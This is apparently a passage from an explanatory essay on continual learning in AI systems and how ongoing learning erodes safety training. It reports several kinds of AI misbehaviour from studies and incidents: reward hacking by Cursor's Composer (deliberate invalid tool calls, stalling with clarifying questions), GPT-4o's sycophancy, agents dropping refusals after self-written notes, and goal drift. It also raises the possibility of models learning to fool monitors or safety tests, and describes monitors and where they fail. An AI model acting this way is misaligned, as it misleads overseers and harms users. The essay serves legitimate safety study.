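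All these networks were small because a similar study of large language models would have cost too much, so it is unclear how many rounds of further training a language model could go through before developing the same problem.

### Replay, add-on weights and springs

The simplest remedy for forgetting is *replay*, which mixes old examples into the new training. In the two-weight example, training on both tasks together ends at weights of about (1.02, 2.80), with errors of 0.33 on task A and 0.03 on task B. But the store of old examples has to grow as the system gains experience. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, add that it is hard to choose what to replay because current language models are trained in several stages.

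Another remedy is to freeze the original weights and train a small set of new ones beside them. The usual method is *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA). A layer of a network might have a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, nearly 17 million in all. LoRA multiplies two much smaller grids, such as one of 4,096 by 16 and one of 16 by 4,096, and adds the result to the original grid. Together, these two smaller grids contain about 131,000 weights, less than 1% of the number in the original.

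Removing the strips restores the original model exactly. But while they are in place, they affect every answer, so they can still cause forgetting. A developer can train separate strips for each task, but then the system has to select the right ones, and what it learns on one task doesn't help with the next.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues' method, *elastic weight consolidation*, needs neither old examples nor new weights. It adds a penalty to the error that training tries to reduce:

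L = L_new + Σ (λ/2) · F_i · (θ_i − θ_i*)²

L_new is the error on the new task. θ_i is the current value of weight i, and θ_i* is its value at the end of training on the old task. The penalty acts like a spring that pulls each weight back toward θ_i*. F_i is the spring's stiffness, an estimate of how sharply the old task's error rises when that weight moves. λ sets how much the old task matters compared with the new one, and Σ adds up the penalties for all the weights.

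In the two-weight example, F is 20 for *u* and 0.2 for *v*. With λ = 1, the network ends at (1.02, 2.80) again, this time without seeing any examples of task A. If both springs had the same average stiffness, the network would stop at about (1.28, 1.28) with half of its error on task B remaining. (The springs match task A's error exactly in this example. In a real network they only approximate it, and the approximation gets worse as the weights move further.)

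Kirkpatrick and colleagues first tested elastic weight consolidation on handwritten digits, making each new task by scrambling the pixels in a different fixed way. With ordinary training, the network forgot the earlier tasks. Penalizing changes to every weight equally prevented it from learning the later ones properly. With elastic weight consolidation, it learned many tasks in a row with only a modest rise in errors. A 2025 replication by Loke, Quadri and colleagues, also called *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, confirmed that the method greatly reduces forgetting but makes new tasks slightly harder to learn.

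A harder test used ten Atari games, with human-level play worth one point per game. Without the springs, the program's total score stayed below one point because it never learned to play more than one game at a time. With the springs, it learned to play several, though it also replayed recent experience from each game.

### Newer ways to change the weights

Chan points out in *What happens after we solve continual learning?* that large language models forget less than small networks, because they have more capacity and their tasks interfere less, but they can still forget a lot. When Lin and colleagues taught 1,000 trivia facts, one at a time, to a language model with 1.3 billion weights, its score on a separate set of general questions fell by 89% with full fine-tuning and by 71% with LoRA.

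With their own method, *sparse memory fine-tuning*, the score fell by 11%, and the model learned the new facts at least as well. Part of the network is a pool of a million memory slots, of which it uses only a small number for each token. When a new fact arrives, training changes only the 500 slots that best fit this score:

(share of the new fact's lookups that use the slot) · log((1,000 + 1) / (n + 1))

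n is how many of 1,000 batches of ordinary text also use the slot. If all of them use it, perhaps because it helps with grammar, the logarithm is zero and training does not change the slot. If only nine do, the logarithm is about 4.6. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) added such slots to models that had already finished their main training and again found minimal forgetting, while full fine-tuning badly damaged mathematical reasoning. Both sets of experiments taught the models facts, and a skill may not fit into a few hundred slots as easily.

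*Self-distillation* protects old abilities by using the model as its own teacher. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, give the model a request together with an example of a good answer. This copy is the teacher. The student is the same model without the example. The student writes an answer *y* to the request *x*, and training reduces the average of

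log( P_student(y | x) / P_teacher(y | x, c) )

where *c* is the example. Suppose the lesson is to write dates with the day first. If the student gives a month-first answer a probability of 0.9 and the teacher gives it 0.1, the logarithm is about 2.2, so training makes that answer less likely. If the lesson has no bearing on an answer, the two probabilities are about equal and the logarithm is near zero. Ordinary fine-tuning instead makes the model copy the example word for word, including details of style that have nothing to do with the lesson.

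Shenfeld and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion weights on science questions, software tools and medical reasoning, one after another. The model kept each skill while learning the next when it was trained with self-distillation, but each skill declined quickly under ordinary fine-tuning once training moved on.

They also taught the model about natural disasters that happened after its original training. After self-distillation, it answered 89% of the questions entirely correctly, compared with 80% after ordinary fine-tuning. On questions that used the new facts indirectly, the scores were 98% and 80%. Self-distillation took about two and a half times as much computation and did not eliminate forgetting. It also did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on a model with 3 billion weights, which was too weak at in-context learning to be a good teacher.

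*Learning without Overwriting* (2026) proves, under simplifying assumptions, that ordinary fine-tuning drives the probability of an old, correct line of reasoning towards zero if that reasoning conflicts with the new task, whereas self-distillation can preserve it. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) applied a similar method to programming problems. The method balanced learning the new task with keeping other abilities better than GRPO, a standard method that has the model try each problem several times and reinforces the better attempts.

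*Nested Learning* (2025), from Google, presents Hope, a model in which some blocks of weights change often and others rarely, so the fast blocks can pick up recent material while the slow ones keep general knowledge. The tests included finding details in long texts and answering questions about long medical records. Those tasks measure how well a model uses what it has just read, so they are weak evidence of how much it would forget over a year of use.

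Other methods train the model while it is working. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) describes TTT-E2E, which adjusts part of the network to predict the next token of the document the model is reading, so the weights store some of its content. TTRL has a model answer the same question many times and rewards agreement with its most common answer. This needs no answer key, but if the most common answer is wrong, the training reinforces the mistake. Some of these systems reset the weights after each task, so what they learn doesn't last.

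### Leaving the weights alone

The products that leading companies sell mostly learn through text. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) gives Anthropic's Claude Cowork, an assistant for office work, and OpenAI's Codex, a coding agent, as examples. Both have set procedures for saving memories and skills, and the model chooses what to save. Google's Hope and Meta's sparse memory are research projects. (Some coding tools do get new weights frequently, trained on which suggestions their users accept.)

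The simplest method is to keep the whole conversation in the input and summarise it when it gets too long. A system can also write notes. In OpenClaw, an open-source agent that *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes, the notes are text files in an ordinary folder. The harness puts their contents into the model's input on every turn and by default cuts off any file after 20,000 characters. The agent can edit the files, including those that contain its own instructions.

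When there are too many notes to load at once, the harness searches for relevant ones. A *skill file* holds instructions for a recurring task, sometimes with program code. In *ContinualSkillBench* (2026), an agent works through 100 related tasks and can write or revise its skill files after each one. Working through the tasks in order generally helped, but the benefit varied greatly between models and subjects.

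Saving what a system learns as text avoids overwriting the model's weights but can cause similar problems. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) found that notes can deteriorate when a model keeps rewriting them. For example, the model may merge lessons from different kinds of problems into a single rule. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) found interference between tasks in a series of code repairs. A saved skill could help with the type of bug it came from but lower overall performance if the harness also retrieved it for other types.

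### What happens to one correction

In the earlier example, a user tells an assistant that her company writes dates with the day first. Where the system stores this correction determines how long it lasts and how she can delete it.

| Where the correction is | How long it lasts | How to delete it |
|---|---|---|
| Current input | Until the session ends or a summary leaves it out | Close the conversation |
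| Note that the harness always loads | Until someone edits the file | Delete the line |
| Record that the harness searches for | Indefinitely, but it works only when retrieved | Delete the record |
| Skill file for writing reports | As long as the file, and only for reports | Edit the file |
| Add-on weights for her company | Until the company removes or retrains them | Remove them, along with everything else they hold |
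| Memory slots in the network | Until later training changes the same slots | Restore the old values, if the developer kept them |
| All the weights | Until later training overwrites it | Go back to an earlier version and lose all later learning |

Replay, elastic weight consolidation and self-distillation usually store a correction across all the weights. With replay, the developer also keeps the original example, but deleting it doesn't remove its effect on the weights. Training during use changes part of the network, and the correction disappears if the system resets those weights.

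Deleting text removes the information only if somebody finds every copy. For example, the assistant may have turned the user's remark into a note, then used the note to write a skill file. Deleting the conversation would leave the note and the skill file in place.

### How much do systems learn from experience?

A high score on a series of tasks doesn't show that a system learned anything, because it might have done just as well without a memory. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, therefore run each system twice, once with its accumulated experience and once starting afresh on every task. They then calculate

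gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

If a system scores 20% without experience and 40% with it, it has gained 20 of the 80 points available, or 25%.

The benchmark covers six kinds of work, from software engineering to forecasting the spread of disease. In one, an agent answers 40 questions about a database with cryptic names for its tables and columns. An agent that remembers what the names mean needs fewer searches for later questions. Halfway through, some names change, so the agent also has to discard what it knew. These are some of the results, averaged over all six kinds of work:

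| How the system remembers | Model | Gain | Cost of a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history in the input | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | $30 |
| Claude Code, which summarises long histories | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | $39 |
| Mem0, which retrieves notes | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | $18 |
| Full history in the input | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | $18 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | $32 |
| ACE, which keeps a playbook of lessons | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | $63 |
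| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | $14 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history works better than dedicated memory systems. The full history did better than the notepad and ACE, but Mem0 matched it with the same model, and the margins of error are wide. Each series also had only tens of tasks, and the full history of a year's work would be far too long for the input.

Agents commonly failed by forming a wrong belief early and keeping it despite feedback. They also drew general lessons from chance patterns, especially in the disease studies, where they learned almost nothing.

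*AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) shows that the results of testing memory designs depend on the choice of tasks. It compares series of tasks arranged so that earlier solutions or evidence would be useful later with series that were not arranged this way. The arranged series revealed clear differences between memory designs. In the others, memory often helped little and sometimes made performance worse.

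*SCLATE* (2026) reports a more favourable result for memory. In a test with ten models, every memory system did better than having no memory system. But adding a specialised memory system to a harness's own notes lowered the score in 11 of 50 cases.

*Continual Learning Exam*, from October, is the closest of these benchmarks to office work. It has 120 tasks in fields such as law, finance and healthcare, each with five assignments that build on one another. An agent has to pass each assignment to reach the next. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the assignments and finished all five in 23.3% of the tasks, even with feedback and a second attempt after each failure. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 33.2% of the assignments. These scores reflect both how well a system does the work and how well it learns, so they can't be compared with the gains above.

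None of these results covers methods that change the model's weights. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (July 2026) compared eight methods, some that change the weights and some that don't, on the same small model, Qwen3-8B. In one experiment, the model learned to use software tools, then to answer questions about finance, then about biology. With GEPA, a method that repeatedly rewrites the model's instructions, the model's finance score quickly rose by almost 40%, but it lost nearly all of that gain during the biology stage. Self-distillation was the only method that ended with all three scores at or above their starting levels.

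The ranking changed when the methods had to replace old facts with new ones. The test covered facts that had changed on Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026, as well as facts that had stayed the same. GEPA learned the most changes, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26, where 1 is perfect. Self-distillation's score on unchanged facts fell further, from about 0.30 to 0.15. GRPO gained only 1.6 percentage points on average, but among the methods that retrain the weights, it was the only one that did not improve on one kind of fact at the expense of the other.

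The self-distillation result is weaker evidence against Shenfeld and colleagues' method than it appears, because the July version used a different kind of teacher. Its teacher was the model from the previous stage, which had not learned the new facts and so pulled the student back towards the old ones. Shenfeld and colleagues give the teacher an example of the right answer.

In a third experiment, the model used company filings, which contain only faint clues, to predict whether a share price would rise. Self-distillation did well again and scored about 62% on later years, while GRPO got worse because its rewards were so noisy. The best method therefore depends on whether the system has to add a skill, correct a fact or pick up a slow trend, and a deployed assistant would have to do all three.

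### Are notes enough?

In February 2026, the commentators Dean Ball and Zvi Mowshowitz argued that text stored outside the model could provide most of the learning needed after deployment. Ball noticed that Claude Opus 4.6 looked through old projects before starting a new one. It might find, for example, that a dataset had needed an unusual cleaning step two months earlier. An engineer picks up such things over weeks on the job, so Ball saw no need for a breakthrough. Mowshowitz expected skills and context to be "plenty good enough", and thought this would be clear within the year. He also pointed out that companies release better models every few months. Anything a user's system has learned in its weights would have to be trained into each new model, whereas the new model can read the old notes.

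Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning and one of Dohare's co-authors, thinks that a system should never stop learning. He and Khurram Javed founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they argue that the world is far more complicated than any agent or simulator, so an agent's approximate picture of it always needs updating. This is a good argument against a system that never changes, but a system can also change by updating its notes.

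Sutton also calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation, but the published experiments show only that the method prevents loss of plasticity, which is a different problem. In one experiment, the network learned 100 kinds of image, five at a time, but kept training on the old kinds throughout, so the experiment didn't test whether it would forget them.

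Byrnes expects future AI to work more like a brain, with no separate phases of training and use. The best argument for changing the weights after deployment is that some expertise is hard to write down. A beginner who read a retired surgeon's excellent notes still couldn't operate. Language models also have trouble using many interrelated new ideas at once when those ideas exist only in the input, so notes may not be enough for a job that requires a whole new way of thinking.

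The evidence favours notes for facts and simple procedures. In Shenfeld and colleagues' experiment, the untrained model got 91% of the questions about disasters entirely right when it had the relevant article in its input, slightly more than the model trained by self-distillation. The ARC-AGI-3 results show that frozen models with good notes can learn unfamiliar games efficiently. On longer and messier work, systems that rely on text still miss most of the possible benefit of experience. Mowshowitz was right about the method companies would use in 2026, but "plenty good enough" was too optimistic for work like that in *Continual Learning Exam*.

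Those low scores don't show that changing the weights would work better. The July study concludes that rewriting the instructions is not enough in most settings, but it used a model with only 8 billion weights, and larger models learn better from their input.

Computation may eventually matter more than ability in choosing between notes and weight changes. A model has to process a note every time it uses it, while a lesson stored in the weights adds nothing to the length of the input. A system could therefore start with notes and later train the weights on those that prove useful. The two methods may also work better together. Chan's *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting* describes tests of whether a model that has identified its task from the input can limit training to the relevant weights. Comparing notes, weight changes and both together in a leading model on hundreds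 of related tasks would show much more clearly what each can do.

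## What happens to safety training when a system keeps learning?

Safety training normally comes near the end of a language model's training, so little that follows can undo it. If a system keeps learning after release, what it learns comes after the safety training and could undo it. The essay *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* calls this losing the "last-mover advantage". Developers can also leave dangerous material out of a model's training text, but an agent that keeps learning may come across that material at work and retain it.

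Researchers describe four kinds of *drift*, meaning gradual movement away from the behaviour that a developer intended. The evidence for them varies.

| How a system may drift | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| New training overwrites the weights behind its refusals | Many experiments |
| It learns to please whoever gives feedback | Experiments and two commercial products |
| It applies a useful rule where the rule does harm | Experiments |
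| It reaches conclusions about its goals, keeps them and passes them to other copies | Mostly argument |

### Overwriting refusals

Catastrophic forgetting can affect a model's refusals as well as its other abilities. When a company fine-tunes a model on customer emails, it measures how well the model answers emails, and nothing stops the training from changing weights that also help the model refuse harmful requests.

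Refusals may be especially easy to overwrite. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, 2026) cites earlier research that traced the problem to the first few tokens of an answer. A model usually continues the way it starts, whether it opens with a refusal such as "I can't help with that" or with help such as "Here are the steps." Fine-tuning on thousands of helpful answers makes helpful openings more likely.

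The best-known early evidence comes from *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023), which fine-tuned two chat models on Alpaca, a widely used collection of ordinary requests and answers. Afterwards, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful answers to 31.8% of harmful requests, up from 5.5%, and Meta's Llama-2 to 16.1%, up from 0.3%. Adding 250 examples of refusals to the training data reduced GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate to 21.8%, but adding 1,000 did no better.

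Ruellan and Benavides-Prado repeated the experiment with several rounds of learning. They taught two small open models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, to complete program code, summarise German texts and answer science questions, one task after another. Averaged over all six orders, Llama's rate of complying with harmful requests rose from 5.8% to 33.5%, and Mistral's from 52.1% to 68.7%. The order mattered. Llama's rate after learning the science questions was 10.4% when they came first and averaged 47.7% when they came last. The rate for a third model, Gemma-2-9B, rose much less, from 2.1% to 8.5%.

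The same training also made the models refuse fewer harmless requests. Llama's refusal rate on a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones fell from 72.4% to about 12%, which many users would call an improvement. The models also got better at their new tasks, so a company that tested only for usefulness would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

*RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that fine-tuning even on school maths problems substantially weakened two models' safety, though less than fine-tuning on harmful data did. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) found that the examples with large gradients, which change the weights most, did the most damage. Models trained without these examples kept more of their safety training and still learned their tasks.

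Systems that produce their own training material can also become less safe. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested models that had improved by setting themselves programming exercises and solving them. All of them became less safe, and in one run of 200 training steps the decline was gradual. Another agent avoided phishing websites before it trained itself to operate a computer, but clicked on them afterwards.

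Small losses could add up. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) calculates that a system losing 1% of its safe behaviour with each update would lose about 40% after 50 updates, since 0.99^50 is about 0.605. This is an illustration that assumes every update does the same proportional damage and none repairs any. Real sequences are less regular. In one, Mistral's harmful compliance fell from 72.9% to 57.9% when the model learned its last task, though the rate stayed above its original level. Still, the arithmetic is a good reason to compare each new version with the original as well as with the previous one.

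### Pleasing whoever gives feedback

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. Researchers call this tendency to tell people what they want to hear *sycophancy*. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

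A small change in the balance between reward signals can be enough for training to push a model towards flattery. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.4 and 0.9. If ratings make up 20% of the total reward, the honest answer scores higher, with 0.72 to the flattering answer's 0.66. If they make up 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, with 0.72 to the honest answer's 0.64.

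OpenAI's release tests did not catch the problem because none of them measured sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because the other results were positive. OpenAI admitted in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Ratings may not have been the only cause, because the update also changed how the model used memory and added newer data, and OpenAI did not report measuring the effect of each change separately.

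GPT-4o changed through occasional releases, but the coding company Cursor comes much closer to continual learning with its model Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a cycle that takes about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from people's use of the current version, turns their reactions into rewards, adjusts all the weights, runs its tests and releases the result. (The page is undated, but Daily Dose of DS, an online course, places it in March 2026.) In a comparison on live users, Composer's code was 2.28% more likely to stay in the project, and users were 3.13% less likely to send a dissatisfied reply.

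Composer also learned two ways of exploiting its rewards. One involved tool calls, which it must format correctly to read a file or run a command. Cursor at first discarded any example with an invalid call, and Composer learned to issue invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Suppose success earns 1 point and failure loses 1. A task with a 20% chance of success then scores −0.6 points on average, while a discarded example scores zero, so Composer does better by issuing an invalid call. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

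The other exploit was harder to see because it resembled good behavior. Composer lost points for bad edits but not for edits it never made, so it began responding with clarifying questions, which are often appropriate, instead of making risky changes. Cursor changed the reward after noticing that the model was making fewer and fewer edits.

Jackson and colleagues argue that live use makes cheating harder to get away with, because real users want their work done, and that each exploit amounts to a bug report. This is convincing for code that doesn't run, but less so for sycophancy, because the people giving the feedback liked the fault. Such exploits can also arise without live learning. Cursor found unexpected reward hacking in a later model, Composer 2.5, that came from artificial training tasks.

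Feedback can also change behaviour through notes, without changing the weights. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 histories of an agent's past work in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, showing its actions and how people rated them. Each history came with a new request for which the best-rated kind of action was wrong. In one case, a medical agent whose history showed success with reassurance told a patient with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. Leading models of the time, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, acted against the interests of users or of the business in more than 60% of cases when given the histories, and in none without them.

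The researchers designed these histories to mislead, so the figure doesn't show how often ordinary work would produce such a record. They also simulated a customer-service agent that built up its own record over 100 conversations. It behaved well for the first 50. Then it granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and concluded that refunds earn high ratings, and its safety collapsed by the 60th conversation. This was one simulated run with ten test questions at each check, but it shows that accumulated memory can change an agent's behaviour suddenly. *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) reports that, in purpose-built tests, models that gained by breaking rules soon stopped following them. Rule-breaking also spread between agents by imitation, as cheating did in Vaid's experiments.

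### Useful rules in the wrong place

The notes an agent writes for itself can weaken its safety training even when nobody rewards bad behaviour. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent work on ordinary software problems for three rounds and write down the strategies that had helped. They then asked it for malicious programs. The agent refused 99.4% of these requests without the notes and 54.4% with the notes in its input, though its weights had not changed. Some of the requests it no longer refused did not lead to a working attack, but the success rate of the harmful requests still rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

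The effect has appeared in several models. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave seven models notes from harmless tasks, then tested the models on three sets of harmful tasks involving websites and household robots. Compliance with the harmful tasks rose in all 21 comparisons, though in some by only about two percentage points. On one of the website tests, it rose from 17% to 23% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o.

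A longer input can distract a model, so Zhao and colleagues also replaced the notes with extra instructions of the same length. GPT-4o's rate was then 38%, compared with 51% in a version of the test where the agent kept adding notes as it worked, so the content of the notes was responsible. In the cases that had turned from safe to unsafe, the researchers found that the notes mostly recorded how to do things and hardly ever when not to act. A note about lighting a stove is useful for cooking but dangerous if someone asks the robot to start a fire. Retrieving more notes made the agent less safe, even though each note was harmless on its own.

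The same kind of mistake can happen when an agent reuses a tool. In another of Shao and colleagues' examples, an agent wrote a program to remove personal details such as names and phone numbers from customer records. The agent later used it on medical records, and the program left in ages and postcodes that could identify patients.

*SEABENCH* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of this kind of drift. The researchers built an assistant for a fictional user, with 89 files of emails, calendars, health records, finances and other personal data. In each of 48 sequences, the assistant first did five ordinary tasks with feedback and could change one part of its harness: its standing instructions, its handling of memory, or its tools and skills. The researchers then turned learning off and gave it five more tasks, all of which it could complete safely. A copy of the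 assistant that had never changed its harness did the same five tasks.

Suppose an AI assistant prepares a user for a medical appointment by combining a calendar entry, an email and an insurance record, and gets good feedback for being thorough. It might write itself a rule to include every relevant record. If the user's employer asks about a day off, the rule could lead the assistant to send the employer the user's health information.

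Running the sequences on three models produced 720 safety tests. The assistants that had learned completed 47.2% of the tasks, compared with 35.7% for their twins, so the changes were useful. But the assistants that had learned also failed 43.9% of the safety tests, while their twins failed none.

Das and colleagues were searching for failures, so these are not the rates to expect in ordinary use. They started with tests that the twin passed, then rewrote each task up to five times, looking for a version on which the learning assistant failed and the twin didn't. The twins' perfect record therefore results largely from selection. Over all the versions they tried, the learning assistants failed 1,105 times in 3,435 attempts (32%) and the twins 833 times (24%). This comparison is fairer and still favours the twins, but these tasks were also written to provoke failures. One of the three AI models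 tested also graded the answers.

Changes to tools and skills were the most dangerous, with failures on 56% of tests, compared with 39% for standing instructions and 37% for memory. One assistant had written a tool that hid sensitive details only on request, instead of by default, so anything that later used the tool inherited the mistake.

### Conclusions about goals

The essay on continual learning also argues that an agent might change its goals by thinking about them. A capable agent will sometimes have to think about its goals because they conflict. For example, an agent trained to be both helpful and harmless may get a request where it can't fully be both, and will have to decide which matters more. It may also face situations that its instructions don't cover. Some developers encourage this kind of reflection. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic says it hopes the model will examine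 its core values and come to endorse them.

An agent with persistent memory can save its conclusions and act on them again later. If many copies share the same memory or receive the same weight updates, one copy's conclusion may change the behaviour of all of them.

Reflection could greatly change an agent's values. The essay uses the researcher Richard Ngo's idea of *value systematisation*, in which an agent comes to see its earlier values as special cases of a simpler, broader one. Utilitarians do this when they start from ordinary moral intuitions and end up caring mainly about maximising welfare. The result may be an improvement, such as greater concern for animals, but someone who cared only about ending suffering might conclude that killing everyone would achieve it.

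Some values would also spread more easily than others. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research argues that an agent that wants long-term influence has a reason to pass this aim on to future copies, whereas an agent that only wants to finish today's spreadsheet does not. Over time, the more dangerous aims might therefore become more common in a shared memory.

One objection is that an agent can plan how to reach a goal without asking whether the goal is worth reaching. The essay replies that planning already involves questioning smaller goals, but accepts that it is less clear whether the agent would also question its highest goals.

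Experiments have tested only parts of the argument. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues) tested four models from 2024 as managers of a simulated investment fund. Each had a goal, such as minimising carbon emissions, while emails and news reports pushed it towards another, such as profit. All four drifted to some degree, but the best, an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting. The drift was linked to a growing tendency to copy patterns in the input, which is different from reflection. The agents also carried nothing over from one session to the next.

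Safety researchers disagree about the risk. In a 2026 survey of nine of them, eight expected that language-model agents which keep learning would reflect on their goals. Only three of the seven who answered a further question expected this reflection to cause significant goal drift in early *transformative* systems, meaning systems that could do most of the world's full-time jobs or work that earns over half of all wages. Everyone who answered thought continual learning would give attackers more ways to corrupt a model through training. On each of the three forecasting questions, the highest and lowest answers were 70 percentage points apart.

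The survey had nine respondents, too few to represent the field, and every question was optional. The organisers called it "fairly low-effort" and later revised some of the arguments it asked about. One respondent, Mallen, had made one of those arguments. The survey is therefore better evidence that researchers disagree than of which side is right.

### Readable notes and limited updates

The essay mainly recommends that updates be readable and *bounded*, meaning that a system can't move arbitrarily far from the version its developer tested. If the updates are notes in plain language, a reviewer who saw a note that refunds earn high ratings could delete it before it did any harm. An automatic filter could check only what the agent had retained, which is much less than everything it had seen. And if the notes went badly wrong, the developer could remove them all and return to the tested model.

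But the drift that Zhao and colleagues measured came entirely from readable notes. A reviewer checking the notes individually would probably have approved them all, because the trouble came from their shared emphasis on getting tasks done. Storing what an agent learns as text also increases the danger that it will copy itself. If everything it has learned is in a few files, it could copy them and start another agent like itself without stealing any weights.

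Developers can also limit how much notes influence an agent. When Shao and colleagues told their coding agent to treat its notes as references and make its own decision, its refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%. In the tests with hand-written histories, the same kind of instruction reduced the average rate of harmful choices from 71.8% to 51.4%.

### Repeating safety training

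When the weights change, developers can use replay to protect refusals, just as they use it to protect other abilities. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado mixed 500 safety examples into every 5,000 task examples. Of these, 350 paired harmful requests with refusals, and 150 paired harmless but suspicious-looking requests with helpful answers. They used the safety examples in two ways: to train the model to copy the written answers, and to keep its predictions for each token close to those of the original model. The table gives averages over three task orders.

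| Training | Mistral: harmful requests answered | Mistral: harmless requests refused | Llama: harmful requests answered | Llama: harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 52.1% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| Tasks only | 69.6% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 11.1% |
| Tasks, copying written answers | 1.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 77.2% |
| Tasks, matching the original model | 46.7% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 74.9% |
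| Tasks, with both | 7.1% | 60.5% | 1.4% | 72.3% |

Training models to copy written answers nearly eliminated harmful compliance but made Mistral refuse two-thirds of the harmless requests. Those requests were chosen to look suspicious, so it would refuse a smaller share of everyday ones. Training models to match the original model prevented most of the drift with little downside. However, this also preserves the original model's faults, so it suits a model whose safety training was good to begin with. The models learned their new tasks about equally well under all these methods.

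Including harmless requests among the safety examples may reduce unnecessary refusals. When half of the examples were harmless requests, Mistral's refusal rate on such requests fell by 11 to 15 percentage points, but its compliance with harmful requests rose by one to six points. Zhao and colleagues found that agents with examples of refusals stored in memory became safer but also refused more harmless tasks.

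For a model that changes every few hours, the essay suggests a short round of training in the intended character before each release. That would probably be easier than repairing the damage later, based on Shao and colleagues' attempt at repair. They gave a model extra safety training after it had finished training itself, but its score on a safety test rose only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its score before the self-training.

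### Monitoring reasoning and memory

Drift sometimes shows in what a model writes before it acts. Das and colleagues compared the written reasoning of learning assistants and their twins, using the model Kimi K2.5. The reasoning overrode a safety boundary in 39% of cases for the learning assistants and 21% for the twins. The researchers built a monitor that looks for such signs and sends suspicious cases to another AI model to check. It stopped 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones.

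Harmful outputs made up 41% of that test. They would be rarer in ordinary use, so a larger share of the monitor's warnings would be false. Suppose 100 outputs in 10,000 are harmful. At the same detection and false-alarm rates, the monitor would catch about 71 of them and flag about 960 safe ones, so about 7% of its warnings would be correct. It could still help people choose which outputs to check.

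The monitor also missed nearly half of the failures caused by changes to tools and skills, although it caught about nine in ten of the others. The assistant's reasoning today may look sensible even if the fault is in a program it wrote last week, so developers need to inspect the tools as well. Some companies also hide their models' full reasoning, which leaves an outside monitor little to read.

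A monitor that can read an agent's memory can compare what the agent is doing with what it has recorded over several weeks, and may find a bad rule before the agent uses it. An agent that remembers its earlier actions could also explain them better, if it is honest. But if the agent learns from the monitor's verdicts, it may learn to avoid detection instead of avoiding harm. The essay suggests reducing this risk by not updating the agent on outputs that the monitor rejects.

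### Correcting faults quickly

Learning after release could also help developers repair a system sooner. They often respond to a new fault by adding an instruction to the model's input. OpenAI did this late on the Sunday after the GPT-4o update, then spent about a day restoring the previous version. A system that keeps learning could instead practise the cases it got wrong, and in principle Cursor could release a corrected Composer within five hours. According to the essay, however, methods that teach new skills well may not teach better behaviour equally well.

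Fast correction also depends on somebody noticing the fault. OpenAI took two days to recognise a change in tone that millions of people could see, and Cursor discovered that the model was asking too many questions by tracking how often it made edits. A gradual loss of refusals would be harder to detect from feedback, because people who make harmful requests are unlikely to complain when the model starts to help them, and other users may find it more helpful.

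## How can a system that keeps changing be tested and regulated?

If a system gradually stops refusing harmful requests, users are unlikely to report it, so developers have to test for it. But most safety tests take place once, before release, and the results apply only to the version tested.

### When a test result expires

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative illustrates the problem with an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot. Before release, evaluators find that CodeBot refuses to write malware, gives only limited help with exploiting known security flaws and writes secure code by default. It then learns from its users for six months. Security researchers discuss security flaws with it for legitimate reasons, and it gets better at exploiting those flaws. Other users object when it refuses a request, often with a good reason, so it learns to comply when users object. It may also learn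 to recognise the formal, systematic questions of a safety test and answer them more cautiously than ordinary requests. Each of the original findings may now be wrong, even though nobody has attacked CodeBot.

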